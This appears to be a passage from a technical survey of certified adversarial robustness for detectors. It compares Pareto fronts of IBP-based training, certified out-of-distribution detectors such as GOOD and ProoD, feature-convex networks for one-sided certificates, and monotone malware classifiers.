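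*Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that chooses between two models for each input. A selector uses a smoothed model if that model is confident enough, and a more accurate standard model otherwise. The selector is also smoothed so that an attacker can't easily redirect an input, and the certified radius is the smaller of the selector's and the smoothed model's. On ImageNet, the standard model alone had a clean accuracy of 83.4%. The smoothed model alone had a clean accuracy of 57.2% and a certified accuracy of 42.2% at an ℓ-2 radius of 1. One setting of the selector reached 80.0% clean and 28.2% certified accuracy, so about half of the images were classified correctly but without a certificate at that radius. For a detector, it would matter a great deal whether those were mostly harmless inputs or mostly threats.

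### Comparing whole Pareto fronts

All of these methods have settings that trade clean performance for robust performance, so comparing one setting of each can mislead. Kaulen and colleagues compared Pareto fronts. A model is on the front if no other model in the comparison is at least as good on both clean and certified accuracy and better on one of them. They ran 300 trials for each method and benchmark, using an automatic search to vary the learning rate, the length of the clean warm-up, the training budget and the parameters $\kappa$, $\rho$ and $\alpha$ together.

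The table compares settings from earlier publications with retuned ones on CIFAR-10. CROWN-IBP is a variant of IBP that uses tighter bounds for the final output.

| Budget | Method | Published: clean / certified | Retuned: clean / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 66.8% / 52.9% | 71.4% / 55.5% |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 71.5% / 54.0% | 76.8% / 59.9% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 79.2% / 62.8% | 82.0% / 64.1% |
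| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 80.1% / 63.2% | 80.0% / 64.0% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.9% / 35.0% | 52.6% / 35.1% |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 46.3% / 33.4% | 55.1% / 33.8% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 52.4% / 35.1% | 54.9% / 35.0% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 53.4% / 35.4% | 55.3% / 34.5% |

Poor tuning had hurt the older methods most. At 2/255, SABR led CROWN-IBP in certified accuracy by 8.9 percentage points in the published results and by 4.3 after retuning. At 8/255, all four methods appeared on the joint front, with modest differences between them. IBP and CROWN-IBP did better when training put more weight on the clean loss than recent work had.

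The absolute numbers are too optimistic because Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test set, as is common in the field. When they tuned on separate validation images at 2/255, every front was worse.

The fronts help to separate avoidable losses of clean accuracy from those that accompany higher certified accuracy. CROWN-IBP at 2/255 gained more than five points on both measures, so its earlier loss of clean accuracy was not needed for its certificates. On SABR's retuned front, however, raising certified accuracy from 64.1% to 64.4% lowers clean accuracy from 82.0% to 80.2%, and no setting in the search avoided this trade-off.

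A loss of clean accuracy that remains on the Pareto front may come from the training methods rather than the data. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, De Palma's student network, trained with a teacher, reached 43.9% clean accuracy and 27.6% certified accuracy at 1/255. This was slightly better than a retuned SABR network, which reached 42.1% and 27.4%. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, however, retuned SABR did about as well as the student without using a teacher, so careful tuning might provide part of the teacher's benefit.

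The axes of the front also need to change for detectors of rare threats, because a detector that labels every input "harmless" would outperform almost every working detector on both. Plotting the worst-case true positive rate against the clean false positive rate would put that detector at zero on both axes.

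## Guaranteeing only the inputs that can be told apart

The losses described so far usually apply the worst case to every training input, even when no guarantee is achievable. In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a classifier has to recognise outliers, meaning inputs unlike its training data. Some outliers look so much like the training data that trying to guarantee their detection makes detection worse on other inputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore included a setting in their training method, GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection), that controls what share of outliers the worst-case loss applies to.

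### From outlier exposure to a proven bound

GOOD extends outlier exposure, a method that trains a classifier on two sets of images. The familiar images have labels, and the classifier learns to predict them as usual. The outliers belong to none of the $K$ classes, and the classifier learns to give every class the same probability, $1/K$, on them. With CE for the cross-entropy loss, $p$ for the predicted probabilities and $u$ for the equal ones, the objective is

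$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[\text{CE}(p(x), y)\big] + \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\text{CE}(p(z), u)\big].$$

The detector raises an alarm when the classifier's confidence, its highest class probability, is low. In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) trained such a classifier on the CIFAR-10 photographs and used CIFAR-100, similar photographs from 100 other classes, as test outliers. The AUC fell from 90.6% without an attack to 0.2% when an attacker could change the outliers by up to 8/255.

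GOOD replaces the second term with a proven bound on the confidence around each outlier:

1. Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives an upper limit $u_{kl}$ on how far the raw score of class $k$ can exceed that of class $l$ anywhere within the budget.
2. These limits bound the confidence:
$$\text{Conf} \le \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_l e^{-u_{kl}}}.$$
With ten classes and no difference above 1, the confidence is at most 23%. If the differences can reach 5, the bound is 94%, which proves almost nothing.
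3. Training uses only the largest limit, $a = \max_{k,l} u_{kl}$. The confidence can't exceed $e^a/K$, a looser bound that is smallest in the same place, where all the class scores are equal.
4. Early in training, $a$ can be several orders of magnitude larger than the loss on familiar images. GOOD therefore damps it to $\ln(1 + a^2/2)$, which is about 13 for $a = 1{,}000$. For small $a$ the loss is close to $a^2/2$.
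5. The training objective adds the average of this damped loss over the outliers, times $\kappa$, to the ordinary cross-entropy on familiar images. Both $\kappa$ and the budget grow slowly, as in the gradual schedule described earlier.

A classifier that gives all classes equal probability on every input minimizes the outlier term, but it would be a constant detector. The first term discourages this collapse, because such a classifier has a cross-entropy of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ on ten familiar classes. The two terms conflict only if low confidence on the outliers also requires low confidence on familiar images.

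### Why a guarantee for every outlier hurts

On CIFAR-10 the terms do conflict. Bitterwolf and colleagues drew their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures associated with English nouns. They removed the copies of CIFAR images, but many other pictures of the ten CIFAR-10 classes remained. The classifier was therefore trained to be confident about a dog in CIFAR-10 and completely uncertain about a similar dog in the outlier set.

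If a batch contains as many dog pictures among the outliers as among the familiar images, and nothing distinguishes the two groups, the best prediction for all of them under outlier exposure is 55% for "dog" and 5% for each other class. The label is still right, but the confidence no longer separates familiar dogs from outliers. With one outlier dog for every hundred familiar ones, the best prediction is 99% for "dog", so a small overlap does little harm under the clean loss.

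A small overlap between the outliers and the in-distribution data does more harm under a worst-case loss, which requires low confidence throughout a box around each outlier. Because IBP overestimates what an attacker can do, the classifier also has to be less sensitive than the true worst case requires. A single dog image among the outliers can then lower confidence on many in-distribution dog images.

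The remedy is to sort the outliers. For each training batch, GOOD computes the worst-case loss $L(z;\varepsilon)$ of every outlier and puts them in ascending order, $z_{(1)}, \dots, z_{(M)}$. The easiest share $q$ gets the worst-case loss, and the rest get the same loss with a budget of zero:

$$\frac{\kappa}{M}\Big[\sum_{j \le qM} L(z_{(j)};\varepsilon) \;+\; \sum_{j > qM} L(z_{(j)};0)\Big].$$

In a batch with 128 outliers and $q = 80\%$, the worst-case loss applies to 102 of them. Training still lowers the confidence on the other 26, but only at the image itself. Whether an outlier counts as "hard" can change during training, because the order depends on the current network and on the other outliers in the batch.

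### What the last few outliers cost

The table gives results with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, CIFAR-100 as the test outliers, and a budget of 0.01. AAUC is the AUC after the strongest attack found, and GAUC is the AUC computed from proven bounds. ACET is adversarial training on outliers, without proven bounds.

| Training | Accuracy | Clean AUC | AAUC | GAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 90.1% | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0% |
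| Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0% |
| ACET | 89.3% | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0% |
| GOOD, q = 0 | 89.8% | 92.9% | 22.5% | 0% |
| GOOD, q = 40% | 89.5% | 89.6% | 38.2% | 24.8% |
| GOOD, q = 80% | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| GOOD, q = 95% | 90.4% | 80.3% | 52.0% | 50.8% |
| GOOD, q = 100% | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

Increasing $q$ from 0 to 80% raises guaranteed AUC by 42 points and lowers clean AUC by 7. Including the last 5% of outliers raises guaranteed AUC by only 3.4 points and lowers clean AUC by 10.3. At $q = 100\%$, clean AUC is well below that of a classifier trained without outliers.

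Accuracy stays near 90% throughout, despite the damage to detection, because it depends only on which class has the highest probability. A classifier that gives the right class 30% and each of the others about 8% is still correct.

Bitterwolf and colleagues consider $q = 80\%$ the best compromise for CIFAR-10, but the resulting detector's true worst-case AUC on this test is between 42.3% and 48.2%. That is below the 50% that a constant detector gets if ties count half. With $q = 100\%$, the worst-case AUC is barely above 50%. The quantile rule preserves detection on clean inputs, but no value of $q$ produces a detector that separates these two datasets well under attack.

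ACET looks much better under attack, but its 74.5% is only an upper limit, and later tests were less favorable. In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025), ACET missed more than 60% of attacked outliers on average when CIFAR-10 was the familiar data and the threshold accepted 95% of familiar images.

The result is very different for house numbers. The house-number classifier from earlier, which had a guaranteed AUC of 97.3%, is GOOD with $q = 100\%$ and a budget three times as large. Its clean AUC against CIFAR-100 was about 99%, and its accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 95.5% for ordinary training. Few of the outliers look like house numbers, so the classifier can have low confidence on all of them without losing confidence on house numbers.

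Handwritten digits fall in between. With letters as the test outliers, full guarantees raised the clean AUC from 92.9% to 99.0%, although training had included no letters. Average confidence on letters was 27%, compared with 88% under outlier exposure. But at the budget of 0.3 used for digits, the guaranteed AUC on letters was only 3.3%. People find some letters, such as "l", hard to tell from a digit even before an attack.

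GOOD also avoids a second unattainable demand by giving no guarantee for familiar images. Bitterwolf and colleagues compare it with networks that Gowal and colleagues trained with IBP to keep their labels under attack. Those networks had a clean accuracy of 71.2% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 85.2% on SVHN at 0.01. A network that separates cats from dogs must change its output sharply somewhere between them, and bounding its confidence around unrelated pictures restricts that change much less than guaranteeing its labels does. However, this leaves familiar images vulnerable to attack. In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) attacked a GOOD network's familiar images at 2/255, and its accuracy on them fell from 90.1% to 11.7%.

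### A certified discriminator beside an ordinary classifier

GOOD asks one network both to classify images and to have tight IBP bounds, which limits it to fairly shallow designs. ProoD, the certified detector by Meinke and colleagues, divides the work between two networks. A small discriminator estimates $p(i|x)$, the probability that an input is familiar, and an ordinary classifier estimates $p(y|x,i)$, the class probabilities if it is. Outliers carry no information about the classes, so the combined prediction is

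$$p(y|x) = p(y|x,i)\,p(i|x) + \frac{1}{K}\big(1 - p(i|x)\big).$$

No class probability exceeds 1, so whatever an attacker does to the classifier,

$$\text{Conf}(x') \;\le\; \frac{K-1}{K}\,\max_{x'} p(i|x') + \frac{1}{K}$$

for every $x'$ within the budget. If IBP proves that $p(i|x')$ stays below 0.2 and there are ten classes, the confidence stays below 28%. Only the discriminator needs a certificate, so the classifier can have any architecture.

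The formula also preserves a given classifier's accuracy. Mixing its probabilities with equal ones brings them closer together but never changes their order, so the predicted class stays the same as long as $p(i|x)$ is above zero, even if the discriminator is wrong about the input.

The discriminator's loss uses the clean score for familiar images and the IBP upper bound for outliers, because the attacker in this setting disguises only outliers. IBP has to bound a single number for the discriminator, whereas GOOD needs a bound for every pair of classes, or 10,000 bounds for 100 classes. Meinke and colleagues tried to train GOOD on CIFAR-100 and never reached an accuracy of 25%.

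They then freeze the discriminator and train the classifier through the combined formula, with outlier exposure. The classifier learns to be uncertain about clean outliers, so ProoD detects these even if the discriminator misses them. When an attack makes the classifier confident, the discriminator limits the confidence of the combined prediction.

The discriminator learns from equal numbers of familiar images and outliers, so $p(i|x)$ tends to be too low for a system that mostly receives familiar ones. To correct this, Meinke and colleagues add a constant $\Delta$ to the discriminator's raw score, which multiplies the odds of "familiar" by $e^\Delta$. With $\Delta = 3$, an estimate of 50% becomes 95%, but the guarantee weakens, and the confidence bound in the example above rises from 28% to 85%. $\Delta$ must not be learned during training, because a larger value always helps on familiar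 images and would eventually remove the guarantee.

The results below are for CIFAR-10 with house numbers as the outliers and a budget of 0.01. Meinke and colleagues retrained GOOD with the same outliers as ProoD, but with its own architecture.

| Model | Accuracy | Clean AUC | AAUC | GAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 94.91% | 97.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GOOD, q = 80% | 87.39% | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% |
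| GOOD, q = 100% | 86.96% | 62.6% | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Discriminator alone | none | 72.6% | 66.4% | 65.6% |
| ProoD, Δ = 3 | 94.99% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |

ProoD matches outlier exposure on clean data and adds a guarantee, which supports the paper title's claim that the guarantee comes "almost for free". But the guarantee is modest. The discriminator alone has a higher guaranteed AUC than the combination, because the classifier's confidence, which an attacker can raise, strongly affects the combined score. GOOD with $q = 80\%$ may also be more robust than ProoD, since its true worst case could lie anywhere between 43.4% and 76.8%.

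The guaranteed AUC varies with the familiar data. With nine groups of animals from ImageNet as familiar data, accuracy was 97.25%, and the guaranteed AUC ranged from 57.5% for flowers to 67.4% for aircraft. Flowers are harder because many of the familiar pictures show insects sitting on flowers. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 as familiar data, the guaranteed AUC was only 17% to 23% on three sets of photographs, although accuracy again stayed within 0.1 points of outlier exposure.

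ProoD also has a guarantee for inputs far from the training data, where ordinary ReLU networks tend towards full confidence. As an input is multiplied by ever larger numbers, the values entering the discriminator's last layer stay level or grow. All the weights in that layer are negative, so if at least one of those values grows, the raw score falls without limit and the confidence approaches $1/K$. This condition held in every case that Meinke and colleagues checked. The guarantee matters less for images, whose colour values have a fixed range.

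### Certificates from smoothing

Franco and colleagues extended ProoD into a detector called DISTRO, which keeps ProoD's discriminator and adds a diffusion model that removes noise from images before they reach the classifier. At 2/255, DISTRO's accuracy on attacked familiar images was 73.3%, compared with 2.7% for ProoD. For attacked outliers, the average AUC over eight test sets rose from 64.2% to 83.2%. The guaranteed AUC stayed at about 59.5% because it still comes from the same discriminator. Part of the improvement under attack may also reflect weaker attacks rather than greater robustness, since the denoiser's random noise makes gradients less useful to an attacker.

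A second certificate in the same paper comes from randomized smoothing and needs no discriminator. If the smoothed classifier has a confidence $p$ above one half, then within an ℓ-2 distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ its confidence is at most

$$p + \sqrt{2/\pi}\;\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

At $p = 0.6$ this limit is 0.80. For $p$ above about 0.66 it exceeds 1 and proves nothing.

Using this bound in the AUC causes a more serious problem. Franco and colleagues could not certify inputs with $p \le 1/2$ and gave them a score of 0. That is the best possible score for an outlier, so an outlier without a certificate counts as perfectly protected. The reported ℓ-2 values, such as 89.0% for DISTRO, are therefore not lower bounds on the true worst case. A fixed radius would avoid the problem because the smoothed confidence can rise by at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}\; r/\sigma$ when the input moves by $r$, whatever the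 starting confidence.

Certified detection still didn't work well at a useful threshold. When the threshold was set to falsely flag 5% of familiar images, ProoD and DISTRO provably detected an average of 0% of attacked outliers across the eight test sets, and GOOD detected 27.6%. Two of those sets were random noise, which is easy to certify and could account for most of GOOD's figure.

### Where robust OOD detection stands now

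The most prominent robust detectors since then have relied on attack tests instead of certificates. HALO, the method by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, carries TRADES over to OOD detection. Its loss on outliers is

$$\text{KL}\big(p(z), u\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \text{KL}\big(p(z), p(z+\delta)\big),$$

where KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term lowers confidence on the clean outlier, and the second only requires that an attack change the prediction little. For an outlier that looks like a dog, a stable prediction is an easier requirement than proven uncertainty throughout the box. The loss on familiar images has a similar stability term. In a two-dimensional example, protection for either group alone left the other open to attack.

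Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, use no outlier images. Their detector, AROS, fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each familiar class and samples artificial outliers from its low-probability edges. This avoids the problem of dogs in the outlier set, which only laborious sorting could otherwise fix. Another layer treats the features as the starting point of a dynamical system and is trained to make small displacements decay over time.

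The next table compares them on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 at 8/255. In the last column the attacker alters familiar images as well as outliers.

| Detector | Clean AUC | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 90.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| HALO | 83.4% | 67.5% | 48.9% |
| AROS | 88.2% | not given | 80.1% |

The rows come from tests by two groups, whose results agree more closely for some older detectors than for others. With both sides attacked, ATD scored 35.0% in the first group's tests and 37.1% in the second's, while ALOE scored 31.9% and 16.1%.

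AROS's result is remarkable if it holds up. Its AUC was still 76.4% under an attack that adapts to the defence. Without the stability loss, its AUC fell to 17.6% under ordinary PGD. However, the stability theorem applies to displacements of the features near a resting point. It doesn't limit how far a pixel change of 8/255 can move the features, so AROS has no certificate for attacked images.

Other defences need no retraining. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, score 25 noisy copies of an input, take the median, and add a bonus if the scores are both high and stable. Averaged over six sets of outliers, the best version had an AUC of about 59% under perturbations of up to 8/255, compared with 4% for plain confidence. The main tests attacked only the underlying score, so an attacker who targeted the smoothed score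 and its bonus might do more damage.

A result from the related task of detecting attacked images gives reason for caution. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), a stability-based score separated clean from attacked images with an AUC of 0.80 at 4/255. When the attacker also made the images stable, the AUC fell to 0.09, although fewer attacks then changed the label.

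Certificates also reduce clean performance outside image recognition. *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026) describes a detector that flags inputs it reconstructs badly. A version with a proven limit on those reconstructions had a mean AUROC of 0.851, compared with 0.908 for the uncertified version, which remains the default.

### The inputs left unguarded

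One objection to the quantile rule is that an attacker will use the inputs it leaves out. Suppose a detector provably catches 90% of the easy outliers and none of the hard ones, which make up a fifth of the total. On average it catches 72%, but an attacker who can choose the starting image gets through every time. AUC has the same weakness because it averages over a fixed set of outliers. Sun and colleagues raised a similar objection to discarding hard inputs to improve average certified radius, though GOOD at least keeps a clean loss on them.

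How serious this is depends on why an outlier is hard. Some of the hard images in GOOD's training set are ordinary pictures of dogs or ships. A classifier is right to label these confidently, and an attacker gains nothing by submitting them. Others are real outliers that resemble a familiar class, such as a wolf that looks like a dog, and these need protection. A third group may be hard only because IBP's bounds are loose around them. The rule sorts only by the bound, so it treats all three groups alike.

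Full guarantees would not have stopped the attacker on CIFAR-10 either. They raised the guaranteed AUC against CIFAR-100 from 42% to 54%, still close to chance, and made the detector much worse on inputs that were not attacked. The quantile rule therefore gives up little protection in this case. This argument would be weaker for a task where a tighter certifier could protect against the hard outliers with little loss of performance.

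Outliers that resemble the familiar classes are hard to detect even without an attack. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) compares nine ImageNet detectors. Their clean AUROC was between 94% and 99% on photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, but between 72% and 81% on a set chosen to resemble the familiar classes. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found uniformly low AUROC on the hardest category across 21 detection methods. Newer methods based on diffusion models still have this problem, and the best average in *DUO* (2026) on closely related datasets was 0.835. A guarantee can't make an outlier easier to recognise than it is without an attack.

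An attacker can also move an easy outlier into the difficult region if the budget is large enough. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests a detector with a certified limit on false alarms by shifting each outlier part of the way towards its nearest familiar example in the network's feature space. The true positive rate fell from 61.5% without a shift to 21.6% after a quarter of the distance and 0.4% after three quarters. The certified limit still held at every strength, with an average false positive rate of at most 5.8%.

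Whether the quantile rule is acceptable thus depends on who chooses the inputs. If unfamiliar scenes reach a camera by chance and an attacker can only add faint noise to them, the average over outliers is a reasonable measure. If the attacker picks the image, the detection rate on the hardest real outliers matters far more, and an operator should measure it separately. Removing familiar classes from the outlier set before training would also help, because the remaining hard images would be real outliers worth detecting.

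## Protecting only the class that attackers disguise

GOOD and ProoD prove bounds only for unfamiliar inputs, because those are the inputs their attacker disguises. Spam filters and malware detectors also face attackers who disguise only one class, which Pfrommer and colleagues call the sensitive class. A guarantee that no small change can make a spam filter flag a harmless email protects against an attack that nobody carries out, and it still limits what the filter can learn.

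This premise fails when someone gains from a false alarm. A company might want a rival's newsletter to land in the spam folder. Someone caught on a genuine recording might want a detector to label it AI-generated, and an intruder could hide one real alarm among thousands of false ones. Harmless inputs then need guarantees too, and some of the methods below leave them more exposed than an ordinary detector would.

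### A threshold that does not depend on the attack

In the earlier one-dimensional example, the class means were 1 and −1, the variance was 1, and one case in ten was positive. Once an attacker could move both classes by 0.9, the best robust rule almost never raised an alarm.

Suppose instead that the attacker can change only positives, and that the operator accepts a false positive rate of 1%. The negatives alone then determine the threshold, which is −1 + 2.33 = 1.33 whatever the attacker's budget. At this threshold the detector catches 37% of clean positives, 20% under attack with a budget of 0.5, and 11% with a budget of 0.9. If the 1% limit also had to hold for attacked negatives, the detector would do much worse:

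| Attacker can change (budget 0.9) | Threshold | Clean TPR | Worst-case TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives only | 1.33 | 37% | 11% |
| Both classes | 2.23 | 11% | 1.7% |

When only positives are under attack, robustness doesn't reduce the clean TPR in this example. The worst attack shifts every positive down by the budget, and as long as the budget is below 2, the shifted positives still have a higher mean than the negatives. For two such distributions, a threshold gives the highest TPR at a given false positive rate. The same threshold therefore maximizes both clean and worst-case TPR.

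The detector would stay informative even without a fixed false positive rate. An operator who minimised total error against this one-sided attacker would choose a threshold of 1.55, which still catches 29% of clean positives. Against the two-sided attacker, that threshold was 10.99.

With several features, a small trade-off between robustness and clean performance can return. In the earlier example with two features, whose means were ±2 and ±0.5, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 could remove the gap between the classes on the weaker feature by moving both classes. An attacker who can move only positives halves that gap. The best robust detector then gives the feature less weight instead of ignoring it, and clean TPR at a false positive rate of 1% falls from 96.4% to 96.2%.

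### Feature-convex networks

Pfrommer and colleagues designed a network that can certify only the sensitive class, using a single formula. The score is $g(\varphi(x))$, where $\varphi$ is a simple fixed map and $g$ is a convex neural network, and a positive score raises an alarm. To make $g$ convex, they use ReLUs and, after the first layer, allow negative weights only on connections directly from the input.

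A convex function never falls below any of its tangent planes, and this gives a certified radius of

$$r(x) = \frac{g(\varphi(x))}{\text{Lip}(\varphi)\;\|\nabla g(\varphi(x))\|_*}.$$

$\text{Lip}(\varphi)$ is the Lipschitz constant of the map. The starred norm depends on how one measures the attacker's budget. For an ℓ-1 budget, which adds up the absolute changes, it is the largest entry of the gradient. For ℓ-2 it is the gradient's ordinary length, and for ℓ-infinity it is the sum of the absolute entries. The proof takes three steps:

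1. Because $g$ lies above its tangent plane at $\varphi(x)$, the score after a change $\delta$ is at least $g(\varphi(x)) + \nabla g(\varphi(x))\cdot\big(\varphi(x+\delta)-\varphi(x)\big)$.
2. The map moves by at most $\text{Lip}(\varphi)\,\|\delta\|$, so by Hölder's inequality the second term can lower the score by at most $\|\nabla g(\varphi(x))\|_*\,\text{Lip}(\varphi)\,\|\delta\|$.
3. This is less than the original score whenever $\|\delta\| < r(x)$, so the score stays positive and the alarm stays on.

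The score $\max(0, x_1+x_2) + \max(0, x_1-x_2) - 1$ is convex and uses no feature map. At the input $(0.5, 1)$, the score is 0.5 and the gradient is $(1, 1)$, so the ℓ-2 radius is $0.5/\sqrt2 \approx 0.35$, which is also the exact distance to the decision boundary. Because the score is convex, the gradient at the input is enough to compute this radius, whereas multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a radius of only 0.25.

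The formula gives no guarantee for harmless inputs, because a tangent plane limits how far the score can fall but not how far it can rise. The formula also covers the constant detector that always raises an alarm. If the gradient is zero at an input with a positive score, the tangent plane is flat, so the score is positive everywhere.

Convexity also restricts what the detector can learn. Without a feature map, the inputs that it considers harmless must form a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Such a detector can separate a cluster of harmless inputs from a ring of malicious ones around it, but not a cluster of malicious inputs from a ring of harmless ones. Pfrommer and colleagues solve this by giving the network both $x-\mu$ and $|x-\mu|$, where $\mu$ is the average of the data, but this divides every ℓ-2 radius by $\sqrt2$.

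The restriction may matter less in high dimensions than such pictures suggest. Pfrommer and colleagues tried to reconstruct each CIFAR-10 cat image as a weighted average of all the dog images, and each dog image from the cat images, and failed every time. They conclude that some convex network classifies all the cat and dog training images correctly, even without a feature map. The network they trained without a feature map reached 73.4% accuracy on the training images and 57.3% on new ones. In a later article, Pfrommer and colleagues pose reaching 100% on the training images as an open problem. Solving it would not necessarily produce a better detector, since they also prove that convex networks can fit random points with random labels when there are enough dimensions.

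### Radius and threshold together

With a threshold $\tau$ in place of zero, the numerator of the formula becomes $g(\varphi(x)) - \tau$, so an operator can increase every certified radius without retraining by lowering $\tau$, though this also produces more false alarms. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore describe a detector by a surface, $\Gamma(r,\tau)$, the share of sensitive inputs that it catches with a certified radius of at least $r$ at threshold $\tau$. At $r = 0$ this is the clean TPR, so the surface adds a third dimension to the ROC curve.

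The one-dimensional example shows how much depends on the threshold. The certified radius there is $x - \tau$, which gives:

| Threshold | FPR | Clean TPR | TPR certified at radius 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 1% | 37% | 11% |
| 0 | 16% | 84% | 54% |
| −2 | 84% | 99.9% | 98% |

The detector that looks best in the last column flags 84% of harmless inputs. A fair comparison therefore needs a rule that sets the threshold using clean data. Pfrommer and colleagues use the threshold that balances the two classes' clean accuracies, which is 0 in this example. Fixing the FPR at 1% would also work.

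Finding the whole surface takes little computation for a feature-convex network, because one score and one gradient per input give that input's radius at every threshold. Randomized smoothing has no such shortcut, so the published comparisons use only the part of the surface where the clean accuracies balance.

### Results on malware and images

For the malware test, Pfrommer and colleagues turned each program into a 512-by-512 greyscale image with one pixel per byte. Since pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ-1 radius of $r$ means that the detector still flags a malicious file after an attacker rewrites any $r$ bytes. The feature-convex network's ℓ-1 radii were about a hundred times as large as those from randomized smoothing, and both methods had high clean accuracy. Certifying a file took 0.003 seconds with the feature-convex network and 112 seconds with Gaussian smoothing.

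The data contained no harmless programs, because licences generally prevent researchers from distributing them. One family of malware, Allaple.A, stood in for the harmless class and 24 other families for the sensitive one. The experiment therefore does not measure the false positive rate for ordinary software. The norm is also a poor fit for programs. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that reordering unrelated instructions can change many bytes, as can inserting a single byte near the start, which shifts everything after it.

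The advantage was largest for ℓ-1 budgets, where the formula divides by the largest entry of the gradient. That entry tends to shrink as inputs get bigger and individual pixels matter less. For ℓ-infinity, the formula divides by the sum of all the entries, which grows with the input. On handwritten digits, shirts, and cats and dogs, the ℓ-1 radii were at least as good as those of the other methods, while the ℓ-2 radii were usually slightly smaller than those from Gaussian smoothing. The ℓ-infinity distance net, a competitor designed for ℓ-infinity, had the best radii on digits, but its accuracy on cats and dogs stayed near 50% throughout training.

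The choice of sensitive class can affect clean performance. Without the feature map, certifying dogs gave about seven percentage points more clean accuracy than certifying cats, but the two choices performed about equally well with the map.

### Malware detectors that ignore added content

Padding malware with harmless-looking content is useless against a monotone detector, because its score can never fall when a feature appears:

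$$x \le x' \;\Longrightarrow\; s(x) \le s(x').$$

Here $x \le x'$ means that $x'$ has every feature of $x$ and possibly more. A weighted sum with no negative weights is monotone. The guarantee holds for any amount of added content, so it needs no budget. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves a converse, that every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone one by processing the features differently. Monotonicity therefore does not restrict robust detectors in principle, and the performance lost in practice comes from the features that designers use.

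The loss occurs because no feature can count as evidence that an app is harmless. If a harmless app contains every feature of a malicious one, a monotone detector must give the harmless app at least as high a score, so it can't flag the malware without also flagging the harmless app. In tests on Android apps by Herzog and colleagues, 32% of malware had such a harmless counterpart when the detector used only the usual 10,000 features. The share fell to 3% when the detector could use every feature.

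*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applies the idea to MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. Removing negative weights lowered its TPR from 97.2% to 88.8% and its AUC from 98.1% to 95.3%. The reported precision implies a false positive rate of roughly 9% or 10% for both versions, so the drop in performance at these thresholds came from missed malware. Restoring the original TPR would mean more false alarms. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) cites a 13% drop in detection for an earlier monotone detector and proposes a weaker requirement that applies only to malicious files.

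Such guarantees are easy to break by accident. In theory, no file should have evaded the non-negative MalConv by adding content, but 0.6% did, and later attacks were more successful. *Mal2GCN* (2021) traces the weakness to MalConv's embedding layer, which turns each byte into a list of numbers before the non-negative weights apply. Adding a byte does not necessarily increase those numbers, so the network as a whole is not monotone. Herzog and colleagues saw a similar failure when they removed negative weights only from a network's last layer, and the strongest attack still evaded it every time.

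Their own design, MalSets, keeps more of the clean performance. A text encoder and a small unconstrained network turn each of the app's features, such as a requested permission, into a list of 200 numbers. MalSets takes the largest value at each position across all the features, then sums these maxima with non-negative weights. Adding a feature can't lower any maximum, so only the final weights need a constraint.

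The table compares detectors with and without monotonicity by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and TPR. About one app in ten was malware. For the attacked columns, the attacker altered every malicious app from January 2022 on, and the detectors kept learning from 400 newly labelled apps a month.

| Type of detector | Clean F1: ordinary | Clean F1: monotone | Attacked F1: ordinary | Attacked F1: monotone |
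|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5% | 23.6% | 0.0% | 23.6% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% | 23.9% |
| Standard neural network | 37.5% | 13.1% | 17.4% | 13.1% |
| MalSets design | 48.1% | 38.4% | 36.7% | 38.4% |

No attack evaded a monotone detector, but monotonicity was not always the better choice. The standard neural network had a higher F1 without it even under attack, because the monotone version was so inaccurate before the attack. In the MalSets design, the monotone version scored 9.7 points lower on clean data and only 1.7 points higher under attack. The gain under attack rose to 8.1 points when the attacker also aimed to have the apps classified as harmless with high confidence, so that analysts would be less likely to check them. When the non-monotone version was not trained on attacked apps, 96.5% of the malware it had previously detected evaded it.

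Monotonicity offers no protection if an attacker can remove malicious features without breaking the program. It also makes deliberate false alarms easier, because inserting suspicious strings into a harmless app can raise its score, and adding harmless content cannot lower it again. Herzog and colleagues warn that an attacker could use such apps to corrupt the training data.

### Checking every shortened version of a prompt

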